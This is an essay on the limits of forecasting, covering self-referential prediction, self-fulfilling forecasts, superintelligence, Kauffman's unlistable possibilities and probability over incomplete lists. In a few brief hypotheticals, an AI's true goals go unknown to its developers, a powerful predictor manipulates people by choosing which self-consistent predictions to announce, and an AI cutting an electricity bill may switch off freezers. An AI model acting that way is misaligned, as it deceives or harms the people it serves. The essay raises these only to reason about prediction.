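Ismael points out that any computer that turns one of two inputs into one of two outputs could do the opposite of what a predictor says it will do. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes a design that uses a single particle of light. The particle passes through an interferometer, which splits light between two paths and recombines it, and a controller adjusts the paths so that the particle reaches whichever detector the predictor did not name.

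Keeping a prediction secret can stop its subject from defying it, but not always. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that self-reference can't prevent Alice from predicting Bob, as long as she doesn't tell him the prediction. But in a version that the philosopher Michael Scriven published in 1965, the machine has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so it can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Similarly, a chip maker can keep its forecast of a rival's next product secret, but the rival may be able to guess the forecast from the same public data.

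A predictor could also wait until a microsecond before noon, when the box no longer has time to react. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by setting a deadline, since an answer given at the last possible moment hardly counts as a prediction.

A more general prediction, "One of the lights will flash at noon", comes true whatever the predictor enters, because the box reverses only the colour.

### What the machine shows about determinism

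Rummens and Cuypers show that the box can still be deterministic. Suppose that a predictor who can find no consistent answer enters 0 by default. The box will then flash red. An observer outside the universe could work this out, and so could the predictor, but she can't enter "red" without making the box flash green.

This case limits what she can correctly announce, not what she can know. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) thinks the puzzle shows nothing more than this. Nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it, and in his view that doesn't tell us whether deterministic systems are predictable. This seems right about the box taken alone, since entering a prediction is the same act as choosing the colour.

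Ismael gives a separate reason why determinism does not imply that a predictor inside the universe could know everything. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, is enough to fix what happens at noon, because something not on the list might interfere. The predictor would also have to know that the list was complete. The difficulty is clearer in relativity. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so at 11:00 nobody on Earth can know about a solar flare that began at 10:55, although it may affect a radio at 11:03. The state of the whole universe can therefore fix its future even if nobody inside it can ever collect the information needed to calculate that future.

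The box therefore provides no evidence that nature is random. Nor does it show that people have free will, since a box with two lights can falsify predictions as well as a person can.

### Popper's proof and Wolpert's theorems

Popper had tried to prove a similar limit in 1950, and he returned to it in *The Open Universe* (1982). *Can we predict the future course of history?* notes that he meant the proof to cover both human scientists and calculating machines. His main reason was that calculation takes time. A machine trying to predict what an identical machine will work out has to go through equivalent steps at the same speed, so its answer comes too late to be a prediction. Popper extended this to groups of predictors, and so to the future knowledge of a whole society, which is how the proof was supposed to support his argument against historicism.

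The proof assumes that the predictor has no shortcut. A chess program with a stored list of openings can report its own first move without calculating anything. It cannot report a move that it has to calculate until it has done the calculation, but this is close to a truism. Rummens and Cuypers also criticise a 1950 argument in which Popper used Gödel's theorem to construct a mathematical question about the predictor that the predictor could not settle. They reply that a better predictor could return an error message when asked about mathematics, and everyone could predict that message.

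David Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that two of Popper's premises have no formal meaning. Wolpert's own theorems do not depend on how long a calculation takes. He describes a predictor by two features of the history of the universe, u. The setup, X(u), includes the question that the predictor is considering. The answer, Y(u), is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The predictor "infers" a quantity if, for every value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does it have this value?" in every possible history with that setup. Wolpert proves two main results:

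- For every predictor, there is some quantity that it cannot infer. The proof uses the predictor's own answer as the quantity. To answer "Is your answer no?" correctly, it would need Y = −Y, which is impossible because Y is either 1 or −1.
- Two predictors cannot infer each other, provided that the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other. Ask Bob whether Alice is answering yes, and ask Alice whether Bob is not answering yes. If Bob is right, their answers match, but if Alice is right, they differ.

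In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, Wolpert used an earlier version of the Alice and Bob result to argue that nobody can build a computer that is certain to predict the behavior of every physical system before it occurs. *Part II* proves that no physical computer can reliably predict itself, which is close to what Popper wanted to show.

These theorems assume very little. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, traces them to the fact that the predictor is inside the universe. They would hold without chaos or quantum mechanics, and for an infinitely fast computer. They hold even if somebody gives the computer the right answer in advance, because it still has to state a conclusion. A group of predictors, such as a Delphi panel, has the same kind of limit as one expert, because the group counts as a single predictor with its own unanswerable question.

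But the theorems prove little about any particular forecast. They concern guaranteed correctness, and show only that each predictor must fail on some question. That question may be as contrived as "Is your answer no?", and another predictor may be able to answer it. Similarly, *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (2026) uses a standard method for building programs that refer to their own code to rule out a whole family of computable predictors, but it does not rule out a good prediction of one program. Aaronson told Scientific American, in *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, that the limit Wolpert found "always seemed pretty obvious", though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions.

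None of this prevents a good forecast of the price of solar panels in 2040. A forecaster who holds a claim with credence 0.8 is not claiming the certainty that Wolpert rules out. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of an astronomer's computer, which pulls on Jupiter by gravity while calculating where the planet will be, but far too weakly to matter. For practical forecasting, we need to know how strongly the forecast affects the outcome.

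### Forecasts that change what they predict

Ismael thinks that these effects are negligible for the tides but very disruptive in social life, where published forecasts influence who votes and which shares people buy. Technology falls in between, because a forecast can change how much people spend on finding a replacement for silicon but not the melting point of silicon itself.

Some forecasts prompt actions that help make them false. McDonough mentions that capitalists could read Marx too, and could act to prevent the revolution he predicted. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck introduced health and accident insurance for German workers, partly to weaken the socialists. Such measures make Marx's prediction harder to get right, and also harder to assess, because we can't tell whether there would have been a revolution without them.

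A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose that a country will be short of 30,000 battery engineers in 2035 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that one extra student will train for every two missing engineers in the published figure. If the forecast is p, the actual shortage will be

30,000 − p/2

Publishing 30,000 would reduce the shortage to 15,000, so the forecast would be wrong. Publishing 20,000 would produce a shortage of exactly 20,000. Rummens and Cuypers regard forecasts that stay correct after publication as exceptional, which seems too pessimistic for quantities that vary continuously. The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that an election forecaster can always find a figure that stays correct when published, if voters' response changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Ismael's box has no such forecast because it jumps from one colour to the other.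 In practice, the forecaster seldom knows how strongly people will react, which she must know to find the right figure.

There may also be more than one forecast that would come true if announced. When two incompatible video formats are competing, people want the one that everyone else will buy, so an analyst who is respected enough could predict that either will win and be right. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of their own environment, a powerful predictor could control people by choosing which of these self-consistent predictions to tell them.

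Moore's law came true partly because the semiconductor industry planned around it. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the expected pace to about every two years. From the 1990s until 2016, the industry published roadmaps that set out what chips would have to be like in each future year and which problems engineers had to solve first. The makers of lithography machines, chemicals and design software could then aim for the same dates. Chip makers also had reason to keep up because they expected their competitors to. The belief that a rival is close to building human-level AI may similarly push developers to keep up.

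Ismael compares decisions to self-fulfilling predictions, and a roadmap is likewise partly a forecast and partly a statement of what an industry intends to do. Physical limits can still prevent the industry from doing it. The 2001 roadmap forecast that parts of a processor would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but heat kept most processors below 4 gigahertz. If an industry's coordination helped keep Moore's law on track for decades, Moore's law's success is weaker evidence for rate forecasts that nobody is organising an industry to fulfil.

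### Minds more capable than the forecaster

Aaronson replies that Alice can predict Bob in secret, but to do so she needs a little more computing power than he has. Someone forecasting what very capable AI systems will do may have less computing power than those systems.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this problem in a 1993 paper about machines more intelligent than people. He described how science-fiction writers, who could once set their most extreme ideas millions of years in the future, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Beyond it, minds that the writers could not imagine in detail would make the most important decisions.

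*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, a machine smarter than any person, even if they know its ultimate goals. If a person could accurately predict all the machine's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the machine. That contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

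Yampolskiy's proof does not rule out predicting a more capable system with the help of tools. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could in principle have predicted its moves by running the same program on an identical computer. This would not have made them as good at chess as Kasparov. To exclude such cases, Yampolskiy would have to show that the predictor can't use tools, or that the tools would be too slow. The proof also applies only to predicting all of the system's decisions. A beginner can confidently predict a grandmaster's next move if it is the only legal one. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still do better than chance, so his conclusion is compatible with much useful prediction.

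He also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, and Stephen Wolfram's argument that for some processes there is no quicker way to find out what happens than to run them. But Yampolskiy notes that Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found processes of this kind whose large-scale behaviour is predictable even though the details are not.

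### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Arbital, an online encyclopedia with articles about AI safety, replies to Vinge with an idea called Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, we should become less confident about exactly what it will do, but more confident that it will achieve its goal.

Chess makes the contrast measurable. Players' Elo ratings give an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, of

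1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's lead in rating points. A grandmaster rated 2,800 who plays a club member rated 1,600 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^−3), or about 0.999. Suppose that a spectator can guess each of the grandmaster's moves with probability ½, independently of the others. Her chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Part of this difference comes from how little "the grandmaster will win" rules out, but even the next move by itself is harder to predict than the result.

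The same reasoning applies to ordinary technology forecasting. The world's engineers are collectively far more capable than any forecaster, who therefore should not expect to think of their solutions before they do. She may still be justified in expecting them to find a solution. In the spring of 2020, with well over a hundred groups working on vaccines against COVID-19, it was easier to predict that at least one vaccine would succeed than to predict which design would succeed first.

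This works only if we have some idea of how hard the problem is. In 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, hoped that a vaccine against AIDS would be ready for testing in about two years. Small trials did begin in 1987, but forty years after her announcement there was still no licensed vaccine. A chess spectator can look up both players' ratings, but nobody had measured how hard it would be to make a vaccine against the AIDS virus. Similarly, if two agents have opposed goals, we can't predict which will win just from knowing that both are very capable.

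Vingean uncertainty also depends on knowing the goal. If the grandmaster is playing her six-year-old son and has quietly decided to let him win, a spectator who relies on the ratings will confidently predict the wrong winner, and the grandmaster's skill will make the loss look more convincing. Yampolskiy points out that people may know an AI system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Developers who train a system by rewarding good results do not write its goal into the program, so they may be mistaken about what it is.

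Some prediction may be possible even then. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine whose purpose is unknown. If it had metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could guess that it moved materials and electricity efficiently, because doing so is useful for many purposes. We can therefore predict something about the means an agent may use, but much less about the outcome, since a machine that gathers energy efficiently could be powering a hospital or a weapons factory.

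Yampolskiy quotes two other replies to Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people could predict much about the world after superintelligence from the values of its builders, since the machine could reshape the world to fit those values. This helps only if the builders succeed in giving the machine their values. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. His approach is as strong as the argument against perpetual motion machines and requires no assumption about goals, but it rules out only what is physically impossible.

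Even if we know an agent's goal and are sure it will achieve it, we may be unable to foresee the side effects. Suppose a supermarket gives a very capable AI system the job of cutting its electricity bill. The manager can reasonably predict that the bill will fall, but she can't infer from this that the freezers will still be on. In chess it rarely matters how a player wins, but when an agent acts in the world, people may care about how it gets a result as much as the result itself.

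## Possibilities that cannot be listed in advance

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that forecasters often can't even assign probabilities to an invention's possible side effects, because nobody can list the possibilities in advance. He developed this argument for biological evolution and later, with several colleagues, applied it to the economy. If he is right, forecasters will always miss some possibilities, however imaginative they are.

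### New uses for old parts

Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, asks whether anyone can name all the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Tied to a stick it can spear fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. The list has no obvious end. From here the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The uses of a thing have no definite number and no natural order.
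2. So no step-by-step procedure can list them all.
3. Evolution and invention often work by finding a new use for something that already exists.
4. A new use can change which quantities matter to what happens next.
5. To write a law that fixes a system's course, a scientist must name the relevant quantities in advance.
6. So nobody can write such a law for evolution or invention.

Physicists can usually do what step five requires. For seven balls on a billiard table, the relevant quantities are the position and momentum of each ball. Physicists call the set of all possible states the phase space, and Newton's laws determine the path the balls take through it. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) argues that in evolution the phase space itself keeps changing, in ways nobody can state beforehand.

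Kauffman's favourite example is the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that lets a fish hover at one depth without effort. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*, some early bony fish had lungs that helped their gills to supply oxygen. Because the lungs held air, they also happened to affect the fish's buoyancy, and in many later species controlling buoyancy became the organ's main function. To predict the swim bladder, a biologist watching the early fish would have had to pick out buoyancy from all the lung's other side effects, most of which never led to a new function.

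His engineering example is the tractor. In a story he often tells, the engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis designers put it on, until somebody noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to be the chassis. The Fordson, which Henry Ford began to mass-produce in 1917, had no separate frame. Díaz Lankenau and Winter's *An Engineering Review of the Farm Tractor's Evolution to a Dominant Design* lists this structural use of the engine and transmission casings among the features of the standard tractor.

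The tractor supports the argument less well than the swim bladder. Steam traction engines had worked on farms since the nineteenth century, and in most of them the boiler also served as the frame. A designer who knew those machines could have listed the idea well before 1917. Overlooking a possible use doesn't show that people could not have thought of it.

### The adjacent possible and the economy

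The adjacent possible is Kauffman's term for whatever is one step away from what already exists. In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), he says that swim bladders were in the adjacent possible once there were lungfish, but not before there were multicellular organisms. Each step brings new possibilities within reach. In *Dynamics on expanding spaces*, Loreto, Servedio and colleagues (2017) describe a walker on a network of points. Whenever she reaches a point for the first time, new points appear that she could not have foreseen.

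The idea of the adjacent possible helps explain the timing of inventions. Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2015), in *Economics for a creative world*, point out that powered flight was out of reach in the 1860s, but by 1900 there were light, reliable petrol engines, and many would-be inventors could see that an engine and wings might be combined. Simultaneous inventions also fit this explanation. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. A forecaster can reasonably expect an invention sooner if all its parts are already on sale. But "one step" has no agreed length, so it is much easier to say what was in the adjacent possible in 1900 than what is in it today.

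Koppl and colleagues apply all six steps to the economy. They cite an estimate that the Yanomami, a people of the Amazon, have about 300 kinds of goods, while New Yorkers can buy about 10 billion. New goods make other goods possible, much as the swim bladder provided a place where a worm or bacterium might evolve to live. For example, Yusuke Ohki scanned the 2,000 books cluttering his Tokyo flat into his iPad, then founded a company, BookScan, to do the same for other people. Apple's designers probably did not have crowded Tokyo flats in mind. Koppl and colleagues say the iPad "enabled" BookScan but did not cause it, because no law leads from one to the other.

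BookScan has the same weakness as the tractor, which is that a forecaster could have thought of it in advance. Google announced in 2004 that it would scan whole libraries, so someone could have imagined a scanning service for private homes before the iPad existed. Another use of the screwdriver, as an aerial for a short-wave radio, is a better example because nobody could have listed it in 1850 without anticipating radio. This is a case of conceptual innovation, and the difficulty is largely the one MacIntyre described with the wheel.

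### Probabilities over an incomplete list

Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economic opportunity and evolution*, conclude that nobody can make probability statements about such processes, because "we typically do not know what can happen". Standard probability theory starts from a complete set of possibilities, whose credences must add up to 1. Kauffman compares this to a game in which a prize is behind one of several doors. A player who knows that there are three doors can give each a credence of one third, but a player who doesn't know how many there are can't work out what credence to give each one.

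Suppose that in 1937 a naval engineer is forecasting what will power the submarine that can stay under water longest in 1960. She lists three possibilities:

- batteries, which a diesel engine recharges at the surface: 0.7
- an engine that burns fuel with stored oxygen: 0.2
- an engine that runs on hydrogen peroxide: 0.1

By March 1939, a few months after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Ross Gunn was urging the US Navy to study uranium as a fuel for submarines. If the engineer simply adds this possibility with a credence of 0.3, her total rises to 1.3, so the old numbers have to fall. The simplest method is to multiply each of them by 0.7:

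0.49 + 0.14 + 0.07 + 0.3 = 1

All her probabilities have changed, although she has learned nothing new about batteries, oxygen or peroxide. Her original 0.7 for batteries was her credence on the assumption that the answer was on her list. The list left out nuclear power, which took the submarine *Triton* round the world under water in 1960.

Philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility awareness growth. Scaling down all the old credences equally, which preserves the ratios between them, follows a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named Reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that the rule has exceptions. Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests they may be planning a surprise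 party for your birthday. You now doubt the affair, but you have no similar reason to doubt that they are good friends, so the ratio between those two credences changes.

The naval engineer might likewise expect that navies with uranium to study will stop paying for work on oxygen and peroxide. She could then change her credences to 0.6 for batteries, 0.06 for oxygen and 0.04 for peroxide. Batteries would now be ten times as likely as oxygen, up from three and a half times. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule settles how credences should change when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. A long-range forecaster therefore can't rely even on the relative sizes of her numbers, which is worse than having to rescale them.

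Experts can also keep disagreeing because their lists of possibilities are incomplete. In the standard theory, two rational people who start with the same credences and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, show that this result depends on a complete, shared list of possibilities. When new possibilities keep appearing, people can "agree to disagree" because each is reasoning about a different list.

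### An entry for "something not on this list"

An obvious remedy is to add a catch-all entry. If the engineer had given "something not on this list" a credence of 0.3 in 1937, they could later have moved part of that credence to fission without changing the other entries.

It isn't obvious where the 0.3 would come from. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon complained of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all. To test a hypothesis, we usually ask how likely our observations would be if it were true, and nobody can answer that for a hypothesis that nobody has formulated. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that we can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing its content. She imagines someone who is about to unwrap a book and has thought of novels and poetry but has never heard of short stories. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient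 has a good reason to expect something other than a novel or poetry. The recipient may even find it easier to judge how likely that is than to judge whether a novel is more likely than poetry.

De Canson seems right about this, and her reply suggests a method. The engineer could look up earlier forecasts of the same sort and count how often the eventual answer was missing from the list. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that sets the catch-all in this way, from past experience of being surprised. If 6 out of 20 old lists had left out the winner, 0.3 would be a sensible starting point. The method needs a fair number of old lists about similar questions, and a forecaster in a new field may have none. (She could also decline to give a single number, and use a range or a belief function, which leaves some credence uncommitted.)

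Steele and Stefánsson instead doubt that anyone can make sense of a complete catch-all, which would have to cover every way the world might be that the forecaster hasn't thought of. They accept a more modest entry, which stands for a roughly described class of possibilities that she thinks she may be able to fill in later, such as "some other source of power for submarines". This should be enough for most technology forecasts, which are about how people will do a particular job, not what might happen in general.

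They also offer a test of consistency. Someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives a credence of 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather she hasn't thought of. Her 0.2 should equal the average credence she expects to have once she knows what the missing kind is, provided that nothing else about her changes. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in four that it will be something common, to which she would give 0.5, and three chances in four that it will be something rare, to which she would give 0.1:

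(0.25 × 0.5) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.2

If the average had come to 0.3, she should have been using 0.3 already. Someone who breaks this rule will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. But a person can obey the rule and still be badly wrong, because the expected credences on the left are her own guesses, just like the 0.2.

A navy that includes a catch-all for unlisted possibilities in its forecast can expect a surprise but not know what to build. A catch-all can still change a decision. Steele and Stefánsson discuss proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead under every outcome she can list, but refuse because of outcomes she can't list.

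### Quantities that do not depend on the list

A forecaster can also ask a question whose possible answers are all known in advance. "Will any submarine be able to stay under water for two months by 1960?" can only be answered yes or no. The price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2050 could be any of a great many numbers, but we already know what the numbers are, and a kilowatt-hour from a source not yet known is the same amount of energy as one from coal. Existence forecasts and many rate forecasts therefore have a complete possibility space even if the forecaster has missed many inventions, so Kauffman's objection to probabilities doesn't apply to them.

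General wording can have a similar effect on a list of methods. The peroxide engine and the nuclear reactor both produced steam to drive a turbine. If the engineer's third entry had been "a steam turbine", it would also have covered the *Triton*, though she would still have given it too low a credence.

Koppl and colleagues reply that economists can't escape the problem by tracking totals and averages, because new goods change how these have to be calculated. This is a difficulty for some measures, such as the cost of living. To compare 1980 with 2020, a statistician has to decide what a smartphone is worth to someone who used to own a telephone, a camera and a road atlas. Measuring energy in kilowatt-hours or counting the number of people alive doesn't raise this difficulty.

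A quantity may stop being interesting even if it remains easy to count. In 1980 someone might have forecast the number of telephone lines per household in 2020, but that number lost most of its importance when people began to carry phones. Forecasters have to guess which quantities people will still care about, as well as how large those quantities will be.

A complete possibility space does not make a forecast accurate either, because an unlisted invention could make electricity far cheaper than anyone expects. The reply shows only that it makes sense to assign probabilities to these quantities. Kauffman's colleagues largely accept this. Koppl and colleagues think that evolutionary theory can predict broad patterns, such as the emergence of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and that economists may be able to do something similar. Longo and colleagues note that octopuses and vertebrates evolved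 camera-like eyes independently. A biologist who had predicted that some animal would evolve sharp vision would have been right at least twice, even without knowing which one.

### How often something new turns up

Novelty also has statistics of its own. Someone reading through a library meets new words all the time at first and then less and less often. Heaps' law describes the slowdown:

D(n) = c × n^γ

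Here D(n) is the number of different words among the first n words, c is a constant, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Loreto and colleagues find that γ is about 0.45 for books from Project Gutenberg and about 0.78 for the tags people gave web pages on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. With γ at 0.45, ten times as much text contains about 2.8 times as many different words. A reader who has met 20,000 different words in the first million should meet about 56,000 in the first ten million. The chance that the next word is new is roughly γ × D(n)/n, which falls from about 1 in 110 after one million words to about 1 in 390 after ten million.

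Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto and their colleagues explain the law with a mathematical model of the adjacent possible. An urn contains balls of different colours. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back with ρ more balls of that colour, so familiar colours become more common. If that colour has not come up before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls, each in a colour new to the urn.

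Suppose that t draws have produced D different colours. Each new colour removed one colour from the undrawn ones and added ν + 1, so there are now about νD undrawn colours, with one ball each. The urn holds about ρt balls altogether. The chance that the next draw produces a new colour is therefore about νD/ρt, and a quantity that grows at this rate follows the law

D ∝ t^(ν/ρ)

as long as ν is smaller than ρ. With ν = 9 and ρ = 20, the exponent is 0.45, as in the books.

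The model lets us form well-founded expectations about how many novelties there will be without knowing in advance what the new colours will be. This makes it a counterexample to the general claim in *A third transition in science?* that we have "no well-founded expectations" about a process that keeps moving into possibilities we can't list.

This is a limited success for technology forecasters. A misspelt tag and nuclear fission each count as one novelty. Loreto and colleagues also distinguish novelties, which are new to a particular person, from innovations, which are new to everyone. A word that first appears halfway through a collection of old books was usually already in the dictionary. Inventions may follow a similar law, but an exponent measured on books is no reason to expect the same exponent for machines.

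The Good–Turing estimate needs even less information. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German codes during the war. It puts the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind at

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

Suppose an airline has recorded 100 faults in its aircraft, and 12 kinds of fault have occurred only once. The chance that the next fault will be of a kind the airline has never seen is about 12 percent. This estimate comes from comparing each recorded fault with the other 99. Exactly 12 faults have no match, so 12 percent of the recorded faults would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. Forecasters can use this method to assign a principled probability to a catch-all entry without describing what it contains.

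The estimate assumes that each observation is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of possibilities. That is reasonable while the airline flies the same aircraft on the same routes, but not after it buys a new model. It is a poor assumption for inventions over several decades, because each invention alters what can come next, as in the urn model. Even in steady conditions, the estimate applies only to the next observation, and forecasts of how many new kinds will appear become unreliable for periods much longer than the record.

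### Whether the list is really impossible

The second step of Kauffman's screwdriver argument does not follow from the first, though he presents the argument as a matter of logic. A procedure can list things that have no natural order. Any written description of a use is a string of characters, and a simple program can print every possible string, starting with the shortest. Given enough time, it would print "use it as an aerial for a short-wave radio" and, much later, a textbook explaining what a radio is.

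Such a list would be useless, because almost all of it would be gibberish and nobody in 1850 could have told which lines described real uses. This suggests a better version of Kauffman's claim, that people can't recognise all the uses of a thing in advance. This is a serious limit on forecasting, but its strictness varies because it comes from what people don't yet know about nature and one another's needs. It was close to absolute for the aerial in 1850 and hardly applied to the tractor.

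Some of the supporting calculations concern lists that are merely long. Koppl and colleagues calculate that naming 10 billion goods at one per second would take 317 years. Longo and colleagues calculate that the universe would need 10^39 times its lifetime to make every protein 200 amino acids long. Most possible proteins will therefore never exist, so they are right that history matters. But with 20 kinds of amino acid there are exactly 20^200 such proteins, or about 10^260, so a chemist can define this possibility space completely in one sentence.

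Kauffman and Roli (2021) make a more formal argument in *The World Is Not a Theorem* about affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer an organism, as a chair offers a person somewhere to sit. They argue that set theory cannot be applied to affordances, and so cannot provide a mathematical theory from which to deduce the course of evolution. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) has since formally defined affordances as relations between an actor, an object and an environment, and covers unclear cases using "rough" sets, which allow for doubtful members. This counts against the broad claim that affordances resist formal treatment. However, the definition doesn't help anyone list future affordances, because somebody must first supply the actors, the objects and their properties. The claim that future uses cannot be listed is well illustrated but so far unproven.

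Kauffman and his colleagues go further and claim that evolution and invention are not algorithmic. The disagreement is partly about what "algorithmic" means. Koppl and colleagues use it to mean deterministic and predictable. A chaotic system is not algorithmic by that definition, even if its equations are exact. Computer scientists use the word for any definite procedure that a machine can follow, whether or not anyone can predict the result.

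The screwdriver example is not enough to establish the claim in the computer scientists' sense. Finding a new use for a thing doesn't require listing all its uses, which human inventors can't do either. In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind*, Kauffman adds that no algorithm will simulate the evolution of life with all the quantum events that did or might have happened. That may be true, but a program can still produce new designs by making random changes and keeping the successful ones, without reproducing the history of life.

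Such programs sometimes find uses that their programmers never thought of. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program varied and selected real electronic circuits to produce one that would generate a regular signal. Some of the most successful circuits turned out to be radio receivers, which picked up signals from nearby computers by using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Kauffman could fairly reply that the physical circuits supplied this possibility, and that a simulation with a fixed list of components and properties would never have found it. But on that account, novelty comes from a world that is richer than anyone's description of it, and a computer connected to that world can explore it by trial and error much as people do.

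## Why a less detailed prediction is safer, and what that costs

A forecaster who predicts how something will be invented is more likely to be wrong than one who predicts only that it will be, because any list of possible methods may be incomplete. In 1937, predicting a submarine that could stay under water for two months allowed for the nuclear reactor, but predicting one driven by hydrogen peroxide did not. This central argument for vague predictions depends on the general principle that the more a claim rules out, the less likely it is to be true.

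### Rescher's tree

Rescher's *Epistemetrics* illustrates the relation with someone estimating the height of a tree. She puts it at around 25 feet. She is quite sure this is right to within 5 feet, virtually certain it is right to within 10, and completely sure the tree is between 1 inch and 100 yards tall. Her evidence is the same each time, so she can be more certain only by being less precise.

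Rescher calls this Duhem's law, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who compared precision and certainty to the two ends of a seesaw. He writes it as

s × d ≤ constant

where s is security and d is detail, or definiteness. He gives no units, but one way to make the law exact is to let s be the probability that the true height lies in the interval and d be 1 divided by the interval's width. An interval can't contain more probability than its width multiplied by the highest point of the probability curve, so that highest point is the constant. Suppose the observer's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 feet, which makes the constant about 0.1:

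| Estimate | Security (s) | s × d |
|---|---|---|
| 25 ± 1 feet | 0.20 | 0.099 |
| 25 ± 5 feet | 0.79 | 0.079 |
| 25 ± 10 feet | 0.99 | 0.049 |

The product falls because widening the interval adds less and less security for the detail lost. Going from 1 foot either way to 5 adds 59 percentage points, but going from 10 feet to 100 yards adds only about one.

The constant depends on the evidence, so with a tape measure the observer could be both more definite and more secure. Astronomers can predict the date of a solar eclipse in 2100 far more confidently than anyone can predict that a government minister will resign next spring. Detail is risky only when it goes beyond the evidence, which happens sooner in long-range forecasts. If an engineer's uncertainty about a date has a standard deviation of 2 years, a ten-year window around her best guess has a 99 percent chance of containing it. If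 the standard deviation is 15 years, the same window has a 26 percent chance, and she would need a 75-year window to get back to 99 percent.

### When one prediction entails another

The trade-off has a logical core that doesn't depend on bell curves. Prediction A entails prediction B if B is true in every case in which A is true. B can then come true either along with A or without it, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A)

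A detailed prediction can't be more probable than a vaguer one that it implies, because the vaguer one is true whenever the detailed one is. For example, "a fusion power station will supply electricity to France by 2050" can't be more probable than "a fusion power station will supply electricity to some country by 2050".

This holds even if the forecaster has overlooked some of the ways B could happen. The last term includes the ways she missed, so the general prediction may be safer by more than she can calculate.

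The rule compares two predictions only when one entails the other. "Somebody will live on Mars by 2200" leaves more time than "a fusion power station will supply electricity to France by 2050", but neither entails the other, so the later date alone does not make the Mars prediction more likely than the fusion prediction.

People often break the rule without noticing. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a 1982 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent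 for the suspension with an invasion. Each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean "a suspension without an invasion". The invasion made a better story because it gave a reason for the suspension, but adding it could not make the prediction more probable.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, offer a more charitable explanation of such answers. They suggest that people often rate a statement by how good a guess it would be, and a good guess is informative as well as likely. This may be what the analysts did, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on their answers, since she will take a number labelled as a probability to be one.

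### Ten likely steps

A forecast that tells a story usually needs several things to happen. Its probability is that of the first step, multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. If there are ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

If a forecast has ten steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the whole forecast has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true. Even at 95 percent a step, the chance is only about 60 percent. *Burdensome Details* applies this reasoning to a futurist's story involving China and an arms race, and asks, "Where did that specific detail come from?" The question is fair because evidence that an arms race is likely may not be evidence about who will start it.

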